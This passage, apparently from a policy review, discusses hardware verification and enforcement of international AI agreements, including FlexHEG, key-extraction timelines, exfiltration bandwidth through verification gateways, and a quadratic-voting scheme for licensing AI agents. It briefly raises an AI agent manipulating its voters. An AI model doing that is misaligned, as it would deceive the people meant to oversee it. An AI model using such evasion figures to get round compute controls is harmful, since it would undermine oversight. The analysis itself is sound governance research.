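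200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

That is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days if the owner controls every reply and uses the whole data centre. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would reduce the leak, and Cankaya and colleagues report progress on this. Nobody has built the gateway as hardware, and it would not protect against undeclared data centres or a hidden radio link.

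Baker and colleagues also describe a small cluster that both sides secure. The verifier would supply and guard the chips that repeat the computations, while the owner would control what left the room. This would protect the owner's secrets and prevent the owner from tampering with the test.

Arms control offers precedents for physical access. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that, with preparation, checking compliance with rules on very large AI training runs would mostly raise problems that nuclear inspectors have already handled. The preparation includes building chips with verification features, so the argument does not show that inspectors could do the job with the chips already in use. Also, unlike nuclear material, AI chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them.

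Ansari argues that treaty equipment has to reveal tampering but does not have to make it impossible. He thinks even a state would find it too expensive to alter thousands of chips one by one. That is plausible for attacks that cut into the silicon, but not for every physical attack. At the 15 minutes per server reported for TEE.fail, one team working around the clock could take keys from 1,250 eight-GPU servers, or 10,000 GPUs in total, in about 13 days. Seals and inspections would have to reveal those visits.

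### Who gains power from these controls?

Supporters of hardware controls can point out that the alternatives are worse. Without a private way to verify an agreement, states have to trust each other, reveal valuable models to inspectors, or refuse to restrain themselves. Petrie and colleagues argue that FlexHEG could let states prove compliance without revealing their secrets, and could give smaller countries evidence that a more powerful one was keeping its promises. In a simple game-theory model by FlexHEG's designers, an agreement could hold if states detected cheating early enough and feared an uncontrolled AI race. The result depends on the numbers they chose for benefits and dangers that nobody can measure reliably.

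In a related case for open-weight models, Gomes argues that if hardware could verify that people used powerful models safely, governments would have less reason to stop developers from publishing weights. Most countries can't train their own leading models, but many can download and adapt existing ones. A 2024 count he cites found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and 30 of those offered GPUs. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU-cluster performance and China about 15%.

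Critics also make a strong argument that hardware able to enforce any future rule is dangerous, whatever its first rule is. Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEG chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Whoever could approve or block those updates would have power over the hospitals, companies and governments that used the chips. A country that imported its chips might have no practical way to leave the system. Ansari also warns that established AI companies could use the controls to suppress competitors, and that authoritarian governments could use them against their citizens. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by comparison, inspects nuclear facilities with states' consent and cannot switch them off remotely.

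Petrie and colleagues acknowledge "significant potential for abuse". They would require several major states to approve each rule, which would prevent any one of them from imposing its own but would not protect a small country from an agreement among the large ones. The states might also fail to agree on the next update. For that case, Aarne and Petrie consider extending the life of existing rules and keeping a basic set that always applies.

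Chandra and colleagues would give the decision to the people affected by an AI agent. Supporters and opponents would contribute to separate funds, and a formula would give more weight to the number of contributors than to their wealth:

support = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

Five people who contribute 4 units each have total support of 100, while one opponent who contributes 36 units has 36. The agent would receive a licence to use a limited amount of computation if its support were high enough. This could make the decision fairer, but whoever holds the signing key could still ignore the vote. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic or irreversible harms and have not solved the problem of an agent that manipulates its voters.

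*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that using hardware controls to approve individual computations could require substantial access to a developer's algorithms, even if the weights stay secret. The controls also could not prevent most misuse of small open models, because people can run and fine-tune those on ordinary computers. Extending the controls to all those computers would greatly increase surveillance, with a much smaller safety benefit per machine.

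Petrie and colleagues say that a version used only for verification would give states no new coercive power. This is true only if no later update can add enforcement. A treaty could reduce that risk by requiring separate equipment that reads and signs records but has no connection that could stop an AI chip. Inspectors would still detect many violations, and governments would have to decide how to respond. However, the system could not block a state that no longer cared about being caught.
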